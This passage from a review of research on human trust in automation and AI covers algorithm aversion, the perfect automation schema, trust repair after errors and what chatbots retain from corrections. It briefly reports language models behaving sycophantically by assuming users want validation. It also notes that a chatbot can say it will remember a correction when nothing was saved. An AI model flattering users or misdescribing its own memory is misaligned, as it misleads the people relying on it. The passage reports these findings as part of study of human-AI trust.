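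*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) provides more direct evidence about starting beliefs, from three further studies with the soldier task. Participants at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it err, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless someone had explained why the aid might go wrong. The explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted. High initial trust is consistent with the schema, but equally consistent with a milder belief, because students who expected a good detector rather than a perfect one would also have called it reliable.

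### Attempts to measure the schema

Stephanie Merritt and three colleagues built the first questionnaire for the schema and described it in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (2015). One part measures high expectations of automation's performance. The other measures all-or-none thinking, which *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, an article on a related scale, defines as the belief that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all. In two studies, participants filled in the questionnaire, worked with imperfect automated aids and reported how much they trusted them.

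Scores on the two parts were only weakly related. A person can have high expectations without all-or-none thinking, or the reverse. The manager may expect nineteen good lists out of twenty and accept that a useful tool will sometimes produce a bad one. Her deputy may believe that such programs are either flawless or worthless, and suspect that this one is worthless.

Only all-or-none thinking was associated with larger drops in trust after errors. Merritt and colleagues concluded that the two parts may be separate, and that all-or-none thinking is the better measure of the schema. The result fits poorly with Madhavan and Wiegmann's account, in which people forgive machines less because they expect more of them, since the participants who expected most did not lose the most trust. But the result concerns differences between individuals, so it leaves open whether people in general expect more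 of machines than of other people, and whether that makes them less forgiving.

In three later studies of the same two beliefs, people with higher expectations of automation reported more trust, but all-or-none thinking had no such relationship with trust. In two of the studies, people worked with a robot in a simulator. In the third, F-16 pilots answered questions about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control of the aircraft when it is about to hit the ground. These results and the seemingly opposite earlier ones can both be right, because high expectations are related to how much people trust a machine, while all-or-none thinking is related to how far that trust falls after an error.

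The link between high expectations and trust is not very informative by itself, because someone who says that automation generally performs well will naturally say that she trusts a particular automated system. Merritt's group considered high expectations close to a general propensity to trust machines. For the pilots, the cause may also run the other way, since seeing or hearing of the system saving aircraft could have raised their expectations of automation in general.

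Gibson, Capiola and colleagues point out that the questionnaire's internal consistency has been poor. The resulting noise could by itself make the two parts look less closely related than they are. Gibson's group wrote a new scale with acceptable consistency, but it was related to perceived trustworthiness, the intention to rely on a system, and endorsement of its use about as strongly as the old scale was, so noise was probably not the old scale's only limitation.

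The new scale also slightly changes the meaning of the schema. Gibson and colleagues describe its second component as low forgiveness after a failure, whereas Merritt's group describe it as a belief about how automation works. A person can be unforgiving without believing that a machine that errs once is broken, for example because the error harmed her. Neither version treats the belief that machines cannot adjust separately, although that belief is half of what distinguishes a machine from a person in Madhavan and Wiegmann's account.

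### What people expect of a computer that judges people

Workers in one experiment rated people and computers directly on adaptability. Höddinghaus, Sondern and Hertel (2020), in *The automation of leadership functions*, gave 333 workers descriptions of imaginary situations at work in which either a human or a computer made a leadership decision. The workers rated the human as more adaptable and benevolent, and the computer as more transparent and higher in integrity. They saw no difference in the capacity to process data, although one might have expected the computer to score higher. The ratings were similar whether the decision was about discipline or mentoring.

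The adaptability rating supports the first link in Madhavan and Wiegmann's chain. The integrity rating is more surprising, since a computer may have no principles at all, but the questions probably explain it. One of the two integrity items reused in a later experiment asks whether the agent "makes unbiased decisions". A computer that applies an unacceptable rule equally to everyone can seem unbiased and still lack integrity in the 1995 model's sense. Workers who gave the computer high marks for integrity may have been rating its consistency, since moods and friendships with staff don't affect a machine's decisions.

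The experiment that reused these items closely resembles the manager's situation. Researchers in Germany asked participants to imagine hiring trainees for an insurance company, with shortlists from either a colleague or an automated system. Nearly all of the 121 final participants were psychology students. They gave their first ratings after one shortlist, before anything had gone wrong.

| Quality | Imagined leadership decisions (Höddinghaus and colleagues) | First shortlist in the hiring experiment |
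|---|---|---|
| Integrity (mostly lack of bias) | Computer higher | System higher |
| Benevolence | Human higher | No difference |
| Ability | No difference in data-processing capacity | Human higher |
| Adaptability | Human higher | Not rated |
| Transparency | Computer higher | Not rated |

In the hiring experiment, participants rated the system lower than the colleague for ability but higher for integrity, so the two were equal on overall trustworthiness. Participants nevertheless said they trusted the colleague more, which suggests that ability mattered more than lack of bias in their overall judgement. Their behaviour barely differed, since 85 per cent accepted the colleague's first list and 82 per cent accepted the system's.

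Half of the participants had also read that the colleague or system usually did good work but that errors were always possible. If people start out believing that machines are nearly perfect, this reminder should have lowered their initial trust in the system, but it had no effect. Participants may not have believed this about a program that judges applicants. The reminder was also mild and easy to forget, and the researchers excluded 44 people who could not say correctly whether they had read it.

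One explanation for the low rating of the system's ability is that people expect machines to be good at mechanical tasks, such as detecting a signal, and poor at judging people. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) suggests that this may not be the whole explanation. It reports three experiments, on granting loans, reading X-rays and working in the process industry, which described the source of support as an artificial intelligence, a decision support system or a human. Participants trusted the human more than either technical system, regardless of the task. The expectation should have favoured the machine in the process industry, because engineers developed theories of trust in automation for that kind of work.

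The result of such comparisons also depends on which human the participants have in mind. In a later online experiment with simulated X-rays, the researchers described the support as coming from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Participants trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least, and they judged reliability in the same order. If a researcher mentions only "a colleague", participants have to imagine how good that colleague is, which may affect whether they seem to trust the machine more or less than the colleague at first. The manager's initial trust in the program could likewise depend on whether she compares it with the best or the worst shortlister she has known.

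Some researchers still use the schema to explain why people underestimate imperfect automation, as *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* does. But there is now better evidence that people initially expect machines to be constant and impartial than that they expect them to be perfect. People seem to expect machines to be less biased and less adaptable than humans. Whether they expect machines to be more able depends on the task, on the person the machine is compared with, and perhaps on the year, since the students who looked for soldiers around 2000 had encountered far fewer automated advisers than participants in the 2020s.

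### Whether chatbots have changed the expectation

Recent research doesn't clearly show that people have stopped expecting machines to be perfect, even though chatbots often remind their users that software can be wrong.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) examines how people decide which tasks to hand over to an AI. People who generally trusted automation began each task with higher expectations of the AI's accuracy, before they had any feedback, which fits the 1995 model's account of propensity to trust. People who knew more about AI also started out more optimistic, but this effect was smaller. The study therefore recommends showing new users typical examples of an AI's performance, and warns against assuming that use alone will correct their expectations.

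*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which participants overestimated the abilities of AI agents compared with their own. They also tended to see an AI as a single, unified intelligence, even when the evidence suggested otherwise. A manager with this belief who sees a chatbot write an excellent job advertisement may conclude that it can also choose between applicants. People whose first experiences exposed a system's weaknesses instead went on to underestimate it. Early errors can therefore lower people's expectations, but not necessarily make them more accurate.

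People can overestimate an AI without expecting it to be perfect. Someone who thinks that a chatbot knows more law than she does may fully expect it to get some cases wrong. These findings suggest that high expectations are common at the start and that early failures can overturn them, but they do not show a settled belief in perfection. A proper test would ask the same people about performance, constancy and adjustment before they first used a chatbot and again after some months of errors, and none of these findings comes from such a test. Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for one if users' evaluations of language models "reflect expectations more than performance", as claimed in the subtitle of *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026).

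Chatbots also give users reason to doubt that machines are consistent or unable to adjust. Unlike an alarm, a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days, and it will often revise an answer when the user objects. Users may not conclude from this that the system has learned anything, because a revised answer in one conversation need not carry over to the next.

People still expect different things of an AI and of a person. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) reports that participants' expectations differed significantly depending on whether the same question was put to an AI system or to another human. The language models in the study tended to assume that users wanted validation, which fitted conversation between people better than what people expected of an AI. This mismatch may contribute to sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot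 to tell users what they want to hear. The same paper cites evidence that sycophantic AI has a worse influence on people who consider AI more objective. These people find flattery harder to recognise because they believe machines are impartial, the same belief that raised the computer's integrity score among Höddinghaus's workers.

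## Does a mistake cost a machine more trust than it costs a person?

If the manager believes that a shortlisting program is either nearly perfect or broken, one bad list should change her opinion of it far more than it would change her opinion of a colleague. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference could be and what should happen to her trust afterwards.

### One bad list in numbers

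Suppose the manager thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the program is sound, in which case 1 per cent of its lists would be bad, and a 5 per cent chance that it is broken, in which case half would be. Overall, she expects about 3 per cent of its lists to be bad. She expects a fifth of the colleague's lists to be bad, but a tenth or a third would not surprise her. A Beta(2,8) distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate, expresses this belief. She judges him as if she had already seen two bad lists and eight good ones.

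Then each of them sends her a bad list. A broken program is fifty times as likely as a sound one to produce a bad list. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability from evidence, the chance that the program is broken therefore rises from 5 to about 72 per cent. For the colleague, she adds one bad list to the tally, which makes three bad lists out of eleven. Each then sends ten good lists. A broken program would produce ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so the chance that the program is broken falls close to zero. The colleague's tally improves to three out of twenty-one.

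| What the manager has seen | Bad lists she expects from the program | Bad lists she expects from the colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 3% | 20% |
| One bad list | 37% | 27% |
| One bad list, then two good ones | 21% | 23% |
| One bad list, then ten good ones | 1% | 14% |

On these assumptions, the manager loses much more trust in the program than in the colleague after a mistake, but she trusts the program more again after only two good lists. The belief that explains a sharp fall therefore also predicts a fast recovery. How fast depends on how often she thinks a broken program makes mistakes. If she thought it got only a tenth of its lists wrong, one bad list would raise the error rate she expects from about 1.5 to 4 per cent, and ten good ones would lower it to only 2.5 per cent.

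An early mistake should also reduce trust in a machine more than a late one, unless she thinks a sound program can break down overnight, which would make its good record less reassuring. If she had already received six good lists from each, the same bad list would raise her expectation from 1 to 3 per cent for the program and from 13 to 18 per cent for the colleague.

### Betting on a model after watching it work

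The best-known evidence that people penalize machines for mistakes comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). The title refers to people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over an algorithm that forecasts better. Five studies tested whether seeing the algorithm err was a cause.

In three of the studies, people in a laboratory at the Wharton business school acted as admissions officers. They saw eight pieces of information about each real former applicant, such as test scores and essay quality, and forecast how the applicant had ranked among classmates on a measure of success. A statistical model built from the same kind of data also forecast the rankings. In the other two studies, online participants forecast how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers.

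Except in Study 2, participants were first assigned to watch the model forecast, make forecasts themselves, do both, or do neither. Those who watched or made forecasts saw the true result after each of 15 forecasts, or 10 in the airline task. All participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or the human's would determine their bonus. In the first admissions study, one choice covered ten forecasts, and participants earned a dollar for each that came within five percentiles of the truth. In the airline task, they bet on a single forecast, which earned a dollar if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for every rank by which it missed.

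| Study | Human alternative | Participants | Average error, model and human | Correlation between seeing both forecast and betting on the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, admissions | The participant | 361 | 22.1 and 26.6 percentiles | .38 |
| 3a, airlines | The participant | 410 | 4.5 and 8.9 ranks | .12 |
| 3b, airlines | The participant | 1,036 | 4.3 and 8.3 ranks | .15 |
| 4, admissions | An earlier participant | 354 | 22.0 and 26.6 percentiles | .23 |

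The correlations are derived from the published test statistics and compare people who had seen both forecasters with people who had not seen the model. A correlation of 0 would mean that the experience made no difference to the bet. The effect appeared in all four studies but was large only in Study 1. *Replication report resources*, a set of undated course notes, puts the drop in the share of people betting on the model in Study 3b at about 14 percentage points. The notes add that Jung and Seiter found a similar effect when they repeated that study in 2021.

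Of the participants who saw both forecasters, 83 per cent saw the model do better. Even these people bet on the model less often than those who had never seen its forecasts, although in Study 3a the difference could have been due to chance. Seeing the human's errors did not significantly reduce bets on the human.

Study 4 is the most relevant for comparing machines with other people, because the human in the other studies was the participant, and people may be lenient with themselves. It is also the only study in which watching the human significantly lowered confidence in the human. On a five-point scale, confidence in the human, an earlier participant, was 2.79 among people who had watched only that person and 3.11 among people who had watched neither forecaster. For the model, the figures were 2.86 and 3.30. Confidence in the model fell somewhat more, although its errors were smaller,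 but the gap is much narrower than in Study 1, where participants judged the model against themselves.

Participants also expected far too much at the start. Those in Study 3b who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17. The model actually got 6 right, and participants got 2. People who had seen the model's forecasts expected 15 from it, and people who had made their own forecasts expected about 8 from themselves. The estimate for the model fell by more states, but both estimates fell by about half. This looks more like people correcting inflated expectations than deciding the model was broken, and they still expected it to be exactly right more often than they would be.

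That makes their bets harder to explain. In Study 3b, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63 per cent of those who had not seen it work bet on it, compared with 55 per cent of those who had. Across the five studies, people who were equally confident in the model and the human mostly chose the human, especially after they had seen the model work. If the manager thinks her own list and the program's are about equally good, she may go with her own. A modest loss of confidence in the program can therefore be enough to make her switch to her own list.

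In Studies 2 to 4, Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants to compare the model with the human on particular skills, from 1 (model much better) to 5 (human much better). Participants rated the human better at learning from mistakes (averages of 3.7 to 3.9) and improving with practice (3.6 to 3.9), and the model better at weighing information consistently (2.1 to 2.5). They seem to have expected the model to stay constant and the human to adapt. The researchers called these questions exploratory and did not test whether the answers explained the bets.

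People barely improved with practice in this task, despite their reputation for learning. In Study 2, all 206 participants watched the model and made their own forecasts with feedback. Their forecasts were off by an average of 29.1 percentiles in the practice rounds and 28.6 in the paid ones.

These experiments cannot test the recovery in the worked example, because participants never saw a machine make one clear mistake and then get everything right again. A forecast of someone's exact percentile is nearly always wrong by some amount, so participants saw errors of different sizes throughout.

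### One blunder among nine good recommendations

Rieger, Roesler and Manzey came closer to that situation in their three experiments on loans, X-rays and a chemical plant. Each participant decided ten cases with advice supposedly from an AI, a conventional system or an experienced colleague. The researchers described the adviser as more than 90 per cent reliable. For half of the participants, the seventh recommendation was absurd. In the loan task, the adviser recommended lending the full amount to someone with no job and heavy debts. In the X-ray task, it reported that 8 per cent of an image looked suspicious when the true figure was 59 per cent.

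After the tenth case, participants rated their trust from 0 to 100. They trusted the colleague more than the AI, by 8 points for loans, 17 for X-rays and 12 for the chemical plant. The blunder clearly lowered trust in the X-ray and plant experiments. The effect was less certain for loans, where average trust was 78 with the blunder and 81 without it. In the loan and X-ray experiments, the loss of trust did not depend on whether the AI or the colleague had blundered, and the researchers reported no such dependence for the plant.

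The timing of the questionnaire weakens this evidence. Participants answered it after seeing six good recommendations, the blunder and then three more good ones. In the worked example, nine good lists and one bad one would leave the manager expecting 1.3 per cent bad lists from the program, compared with 1.0 after ten good ones. Trust in a machine could therefore have fallen sharply at the seventh case and recovered by the tenth without affecting the answers. The researchers also excluded anyone who had followed the absurd advice exactly, because they could not tell inattention from excessive trust. This exclusion was sensible, but it may have removed some of the people who trusted their agent most.

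The reliability ratings are harder to reconcile with the perfect automation schema. Every agent was right in at least nine cases out of ten, yet participants rated reliability at an average of 85 per cent for loans, 77 per cent for X-rays and 75 per cent for the chemical plant. People who thought a machine was either sound or broken should have rated its reliability close to 99 per cent by the end.

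Kares (2023), in *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support*, also found little difference in a setting close to the manager's. Participants reacted to a mostly male preselection of applicants in much the same way whether people, software or a combination of the two had made it.

### Falling and recovering without an apology

In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023) tracked trust across three phases of their X-ray experiment with an AI, a human expert and a human novice. The support was perfect in the first phase, made mistakes in the second and was perfect again in the third. Nobody apologised for the errors or explained them, so any recovery in trust had to come from the later performance.

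Participants' trust and their use of the advice both rose, fell when the mistakes began and recovered when the mistakes stopped. They forgave the AI, the expert and the novice to a similar extent. This is evidence against the worked example, in which trust in the machine should drop further than trust in either human and then rebound more quickly.

Rieger, Manzey and colleagues made this pattern a separate concept in the glossary entry *Imperfect Automation Schema*. They describe trust in AI as lower than trust in human experts throughout, and trust in both as slow to recover after a failure. A manager who thinks this way would expect the program, like the colleague, to be a fairly good shortlister with ordinary faults. One bad list would lower her opinion moderately, and she would need several good ones to restore it.

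Engineers who model trust have also had to account for its slow recovery. In a simple linear model, next-round trust is aT + bP + c, where T is current trust, P is the machine's latest performance and a, b and c are constants. This treats good and bad performance symmetrically, so it cannot describe people who lose trust quickly and regain it slowly. Williams, Chapman and colleagues instead use one set of constants when performance is below a threshold and another when it is above (*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, 2025). They fitted their model to each of 51 people who supervised simulated robots searching for survivors, and to groups of those people who reacted alike.

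Fitting a model to each person's data separately helps because an average curve that falls and recovers at a moderate pace could combine some people who give up on a machine at once with others who hardly react. But the robot study had no human agent for comparison, and participants chose how widely the robots spread out, so a poor search could be partly their own fault.

In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller studied successive forecasts after an otherwise good adviser had given bad advice. They did not confirm algorithm aversion, but with 87 participants they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in Dietvorst's airline studies.

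### Why the experiments disagree

The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose between two forecasters, with money at stake, while the Rieger group asked people to rate the one agent they had worked with. If someone's trust in a program falls from slightly above her trust in a colleague to slightly below it, her rating of the program will change only a little, but she will switch her bet to the colleague. A small loss of trust can therefore look like strong aversion when researchers measure it with bets.

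The studies also compared machines with people of different skill levels. Dietvorst's participants compared the model with themselves or another student, and they were more confident in the model before they saw any forecasts. The choice of human can explain why people initially trust a machine more than a person in some studies and less in others, but not why a machine would lose more trust after an error, since participants in the later X-ray experiment forgave the novice and the AI about equally.

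The type of error may matter more than the type of task. Dietvorst's effect appeared both in judging applicants and in ranking states by air traffic, and participants in the Rieger group's first three experiments trusted the human most whatever the task. Anyone can see that approving a loan for a jobless applicant is a mistake. Missing someone's percentile by 23 is harder to judge without knowing how close anyone could get, and participants in Dietvorst's studies clearly did not know.

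The Rieger group also attached different labels to identical recommendations. This shows the effect of the label alone, but only if participants believed the label, and the researchers acknowledge they could not be sure of that. Dietvorst used a real model and real forecasters, so their errors differed in size and kind as well as in source. This is more realistic but makes it harder to tell what people were reacting to.

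Another difference is in what counts as normal. The instructions in the three experiments on loans, X-rays and the plant said that such decisions were now widely made with the help of whichever agent the participant had. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) suggests that this detail may have protected the machines from losing more trust. In that study, 1,199 people read a scenario about either college admissions or quality control of loudspeakers. It said that either humans or algorithms had done the job for ten years, as in 85 per cent of comparable places, and that the system depended on them. Then either a human or an algorithm failed a test, missing 16 of 30 students who would not graduate, or 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers.

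| Scenario and usual decision-maker | Severity of the errors (1 to 6), human and algorithm | Share recommending the one that erred, human and algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, usually human | 4.2 and 5.0 | 55% and 11% |
| Admissions, usually an algorithm | 4.6 and 4.9 | 18% and 19% |
| Loudspeakers, usually human | 4.7 and 5.4 | 48% and 6% |
| Loudspeakers, usually an algorithm | 4.9 and 5.2 | 7% and 31% |

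Severity here combines how serious participants thought the mistake was and how much continued use worried them. They rated identical errors as more severe when an algorithm made them, but the gap shrank by more than half when algorithms were the usual choice. The recommendations changed even more, and for loudspeakers they favoured the algorithm.

The recommendations are weaker evidence about trust. Participants had read that the usual decision-maker was essential to the system, so they may have kept it because replacing it seemed disruptive. They also chose between an agent that had failed a test and an untested one. Still, the results suggest that some apparent intolerance of machines is intolerance of whatever is new. If the manager's firm has used a program for ten years, a new colleague may be judged more harshly for a bad list than the program would be.

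Two meta-analyses from 2025 also show that context matters a lot, though they address whether people prefer AI or humans more than how that preference changes after an error. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effects from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that this aversion varies with context, is changing rapidly and often reflects how researchers study it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not require attention to an individual's circumstances. According to MIT Sloan, more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants supported this.

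On that account, a mistake matters most when it changes people's minds about who is more capable. The manager can still prefer a program after a bad list if she considers it far better than any colleague, and she had no preference for a program she already considered worse. Her preference is most likely to change when the program seemed only slightly better. This fits the bets in Dietvorst's studies, where people who were equally confident in both forecasters tended to choose the human. It could also explain why participants favored experts over AI in the chemical plant, a task with no individual to consider, if they thought an experienced colleague was more capable there.

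All of this depends on people noticing the error. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose mistakes they do not see. Participants in their experiments learned the true answer after every practice forecast, but someone who asks a chatbot about employment law may never find out that the answer was wrong.

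## Do people believe that machines can learn and change?

Whether the manager expects another bad shortlist depends on what she thinks caused the last one. The feedback loop in the 1995 model includes little about how she identifies the cause. In *The Role of Causal Attribution Dimensions in Trust Repair*, Tomlinson and Mayer (2009) address this using a theory of how people explain events.

### Whether the cause will last

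Psychologist Bernard Weiner's attribution theory describes causes along three dimensions: locus (whether the cause lies inside or outside the person), controllability (whether the person could have controlled it) and stability (whether it will persist). *Care to Walk in My Shoes?* (Langlinais, 2022), a dissertation on broken trust at work, explains that stability matters most for restoring trust, because someone who thinks the cause was temporary does not expect the failure to happen again.

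Suppose the colleague leaves three well-qualified applicants off his list. If he had a fever that day, the cause was internal and beyond his control, but temporary. If he was in a hurry, he could have prevented the mistake and can take more care next time. If he cannot read a technical CV, the manager should expect more omissions until somebody trains him. If the post room lost half the applications, the cause was external and she has no reason to think worse of him.

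Now suppose the program left out the same three people because it discards any CV without a standard job title. This cause is internal and lasting. The program cannot take more care next month, and it will discard the same CVs again unless the supplier changes the rule. Some machine failures have temporary causes, such as a partly uploaded file, but a manager who believes that machines never change may not look for one.

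A lasting cause of error reduces trust but can make reliance safer. Once the manager knows about the job titles, she can search for the discarded CVs herself and use the program for the rest. She can't work around her colleague's haste in this way, because it could affect any applicant.

Experiments on trust between people support the account. In *A cognitive process model of trust repair*, Tomlinson, Nelson and Langlinais (2020) tested whether voluntary attempts to make amends work by changing what victims believe about the cause of the offence. In two experiments, an extensive apology led people to see the cause as less likely to recur, which made the offender seem fairer and increased trust. Compensation and structural change, such as new monitoring, appeared to work the same way.

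Beliefs about what caused an offence may matter less when the offence shows a lack of goodwill. Langlinais asked employees to recall a time when someone at work had treated them without concern. Victims who felt that the offender had tried to see their perspective rated that person as more benevolent. Perceived empathy explained most of this link, and the belief that the cause was temporary explained less. A follow-up experiment was inconclusive because its data fitted the statistical model too poorly to interpret.

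People may avoid algorithms because they believe algorithms cannot learn. Dietvorst and colleagues trace this idea to a 1979 article by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, and their own participants rated humans as better than algorithms at learning from mistakes. If this belief makes people give up on machines that make mistakes, evidence that a machine is learning should make them more tolerant.

### Watching an adviser improve

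In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) tested this with 452 online participants who imagined managing a call centre. They had to forecast how many calls a new client's hotline would receive on a given day. They knew the average was 5,000 calls a day and saw six clues, such as the day of the week, recent sales and whether a promotion was running. After eight practice forecasts with feedback, they made a ninth that partly determined their pay.

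For the ninth forecast, everyone received advice from either an "industry expert" or "prediction software". The expert and the software gave identical advice. Some participants had not seen the adviser's forecasts before. Others had seen them in all eight practice rounds, during which the adviser either improved or stayed much the same. The steady adviser's errors averaged 5.5 per cent. The improving adviser's error started at 12 per cent and shrank in every round, averaging 6.3 per cent. Both had an error of 4.5 per cent in the last practice round.

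Berger and colleagues measured reliance by how far participants moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final forecast − first forecast) ÷ (adviser's forecast − first forecast)

If someone first forecasts 4,000 calls, hears the adviser's forecast of 5,000 and settles on 4,400, they have given the advice a weight of 40 per cent.

| What participants had seen of the adviser | Average weight given to the expert | Average weight given to the software |
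|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 75% |
| Eight forecasts with steady errors | 64% | 40% |
| Eight forecasts with shrinking errors | 55% | 64% |

Participants who had watched the steady software relied on it much less than those who had not seen it work. Those who had watched the software improve relied on it about as much as on the improving expert, even though the improving software had a worse overall record than the steady software. Improvement did not increase reliance on the expert, which fits the idea that people already assume a human will learn.

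The experiment therefore supports the view that people lose more trust in a machine than in a person after errors, unlike the X-ray experiments, in which participants forgave both to a similar extent. But the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The gap between the steady expert and the steady software, 64 against 40 per cent, was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers also kept extreme weights, which arise easily when someone's first forecast is close to the adviser's. A participant who moved from 4,990 to 5,050 after hearing 5,000 would have a weight of 600 per cent, and a few such people can shift the average of a group of about 75.

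Participants may also have followed the improving software simply because it had performed better recently. In the second half of the practice rounds, its errors averaged less than 5 per cent, while those of the steady software were mostly above 5 per cent. A separate group of 267 people had confirmed that the improvement was noticeable, but the main experiment did not test whether participants relied more on the improving software because they believed it could learn. The steady fall in errors was also artificial. Real systems that learn on the job sometimes get worse before they get better, and Berger and colleagues did not test how people react to that.

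### Reading that an algorithm has learned

Few users can watch a machine for eight rounds and see the true answer after each one. More often, they read a claim about its record. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) reports seven preregistered studies of such claims, with plans published before the data were collected.

In one study, 200 participants read that either a psychologist or an algorithm had judged people's personalities correctly in 80 per cent of cases. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated the psychologist's ability to learn from mistakes at 5.8 and the algorithm's at 4.5. They also trusted the psychologist more (5.0 versus 4.6), and the difference in perceived ability to learn statistically accounted for part of the difference in trust.

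In the next study, half of the 400 participants were also given a history of improvement. They read that the psychologist or algorithm had been right in 60 per cent of cases in the first three months, 70 per cent in the first six months and 80 per cent in the first year. The other half read only the 80 per cent figure.

| Rating, from 1 to 7 | 80 per cent, no history | 60, 70, then 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
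| Algorithm's ability to learn from mistakes | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Psychologist's ability to learn from mistakes | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Trust in the algorithm | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Trust in the psychologist | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Trust in the algorithm rose by about 0.4 standard deviations, enough to match trust in the psychologist. The wording may have contributed to this rise. Taken literally, an average of 70 per cent for the first six months and 80 per cent for all twelve means that the algorithm got 90 per cent right in the second half, if both halves had the same number of cases. Participants who worked this out had reason to think it was now better than the algorithm with no history. But this cannot easily explain why the same figures did not raise trust in the psychologist.

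Another of the studies, in which 800 people chose between an art curator and an algorithm, avoids this problem by giving separate figures for each period. Some participants read that the share of recommended artworks that sold had risen from 55 to 60 to 65 per cent, while others read only the figure of 65. On a scale from 0 for the curator to 100 for the algorithm, the average preference was 41 without the history of improvement and 48 with it, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Even with the history, participants leaned slightly towards the curator. The effect was similar when participants had a one in ten chance of receiving the chosen artwork as a poster. Reich and colleagues call this the high-stakes condition, but a disappointing poster does much less harm than a bad hire.

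Reading that an algorithm had improved also affected people's choices. In one study, 300 participants chose between a psychologist and an algorithm to assess someone's personality, with a possible bonus for picking the more accurate one. When they knew nothing about the algorithm, 27 per cent chose it. The share was 51 per cent when they read that it was right 80 per cent of the time, and 66 per cent when they read that it had improved to that level. In every condition, they were told nothing about the psychologist's record. Stating the algorithm's success rate therefore raised its share more than adding that it had improved, a result the researchers had not expected.

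Describing an algorithm as one that learns can make people more willing to use it. Reich and colleagues asked 200 people to choose between estimating the quality of an artwork themselves and leaving it to a machine. When the machine was called an "algorithm", 44 per cent chose it, compared with 67 per cent when it was called a "machine learning algorithm". *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports a similar result from five studies of finance or health care tasks with money at stake. The 1,167 participants used algorithms more when these were labelled "learning".

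In *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) point out that most studies show people only the latest performance of a human or an AI. In their experiments, which had 905 participants in all, the preference for humans shrank considerably when both the human and the AI had improved, in tattoo design as well as in law, logistics and sales. The belief that machines cannot learn therefore seems easy to change, at least for someone reading a short description.

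The label "machine learning" may not make trust better calibrated. Reich and colleagues argue that companies can justifiably use it because nearly all algorithms on the market are constantly updating. But Berger and colleagues distinguish between training a system before its release and letting it learn afterwards. The supplier may have trained a shortlisting program once on old hiring records and left it unchanged for three years. The label correctly describes how the supplier built the program, but if the manager concludes that the program will learn from last month's bad list, she mistakes a lasting cause of the error for a temporary one and trusts the program more than she should.

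### What a chatbot retains from a correction

It is easy to make the same mistake about conversational AI systems, because they respond to a correction at once and in words. Such a system is built around a language model, which contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns one text into another. The developer sets the weights in training and normally leaves them fixed while people use the model. A user's correction can still affect later answers, but how long the effect lasts depends on where the correction is stored.

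| Where the correction goes | What changes | How long it lasts | Whose answers it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The text that the model receives | Until the conversation ends or becomes too long to fit | That user's, in that conversation |
| Stored memory | Notes or old conversations that the service adds to later ones | Until someone deletes them, though the service may not retrieve them every time | That user's |
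| Training data for a new version | The weights | Until a later version changes them again | Potentially everyone's |

Suppose the manager asks a chatbot to compare CVs and it treats a "site lead" as someone without management experience. She explains that site leads run teams of twenty. The service sends her explanation to the model along with the remaining CVs, and the model will probably treat the next site lead correctly. If the service has no memory feature, or she has turned it off, a new conversation the next morning won't include her explanation, and the model may repeat the error.

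If the service has stored memory, it can save a note that site leads are managers and insert it into her later conversations. Her deputy, who has his own account, will still get the old answer. To correct the answer for everyone, the developer must change the model or the standing instructions that precede each conversation. One user's correction may never become training data, and if it does, it is one example among many.

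This makes a chatbot's apology hard to interpret. When a colleague says he will remember about site leads, the manager has some evidence that he won't make the mistake again. A chatbot can produce the same sentence whether or not the service has saved anything. On Tomlinson and Mayer's account, she should trust it more after the apology only if the cause of the error has changed, so she needs to check the saved notes or ask the question again in a new conversation. A single correct answer could still be chance.

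Other machines do learn continuously while people use them. Berger and colleagues give the example of search engines, which reorder their results according to what users click on. Some experimental robots also revise their estimate of a user's values as they work. So a general belief about whether machines can learn does little to help a user predict what a particular system will do with a correction.

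### When an update makes a good program worse to work with

Retraining has a drawback that the experiments on improvement leave out. Users also learn about the machine, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied people who make decisions after seeing an AI's recommendation in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. These people do best if they know when the AI tends to fail. An update may make the AI more accurate overall but introduce errors in cases where people had learned to rely on it, so that the person and the AI together do worse than before.

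Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it preserves what the old version did well. Their measure is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version gets right)

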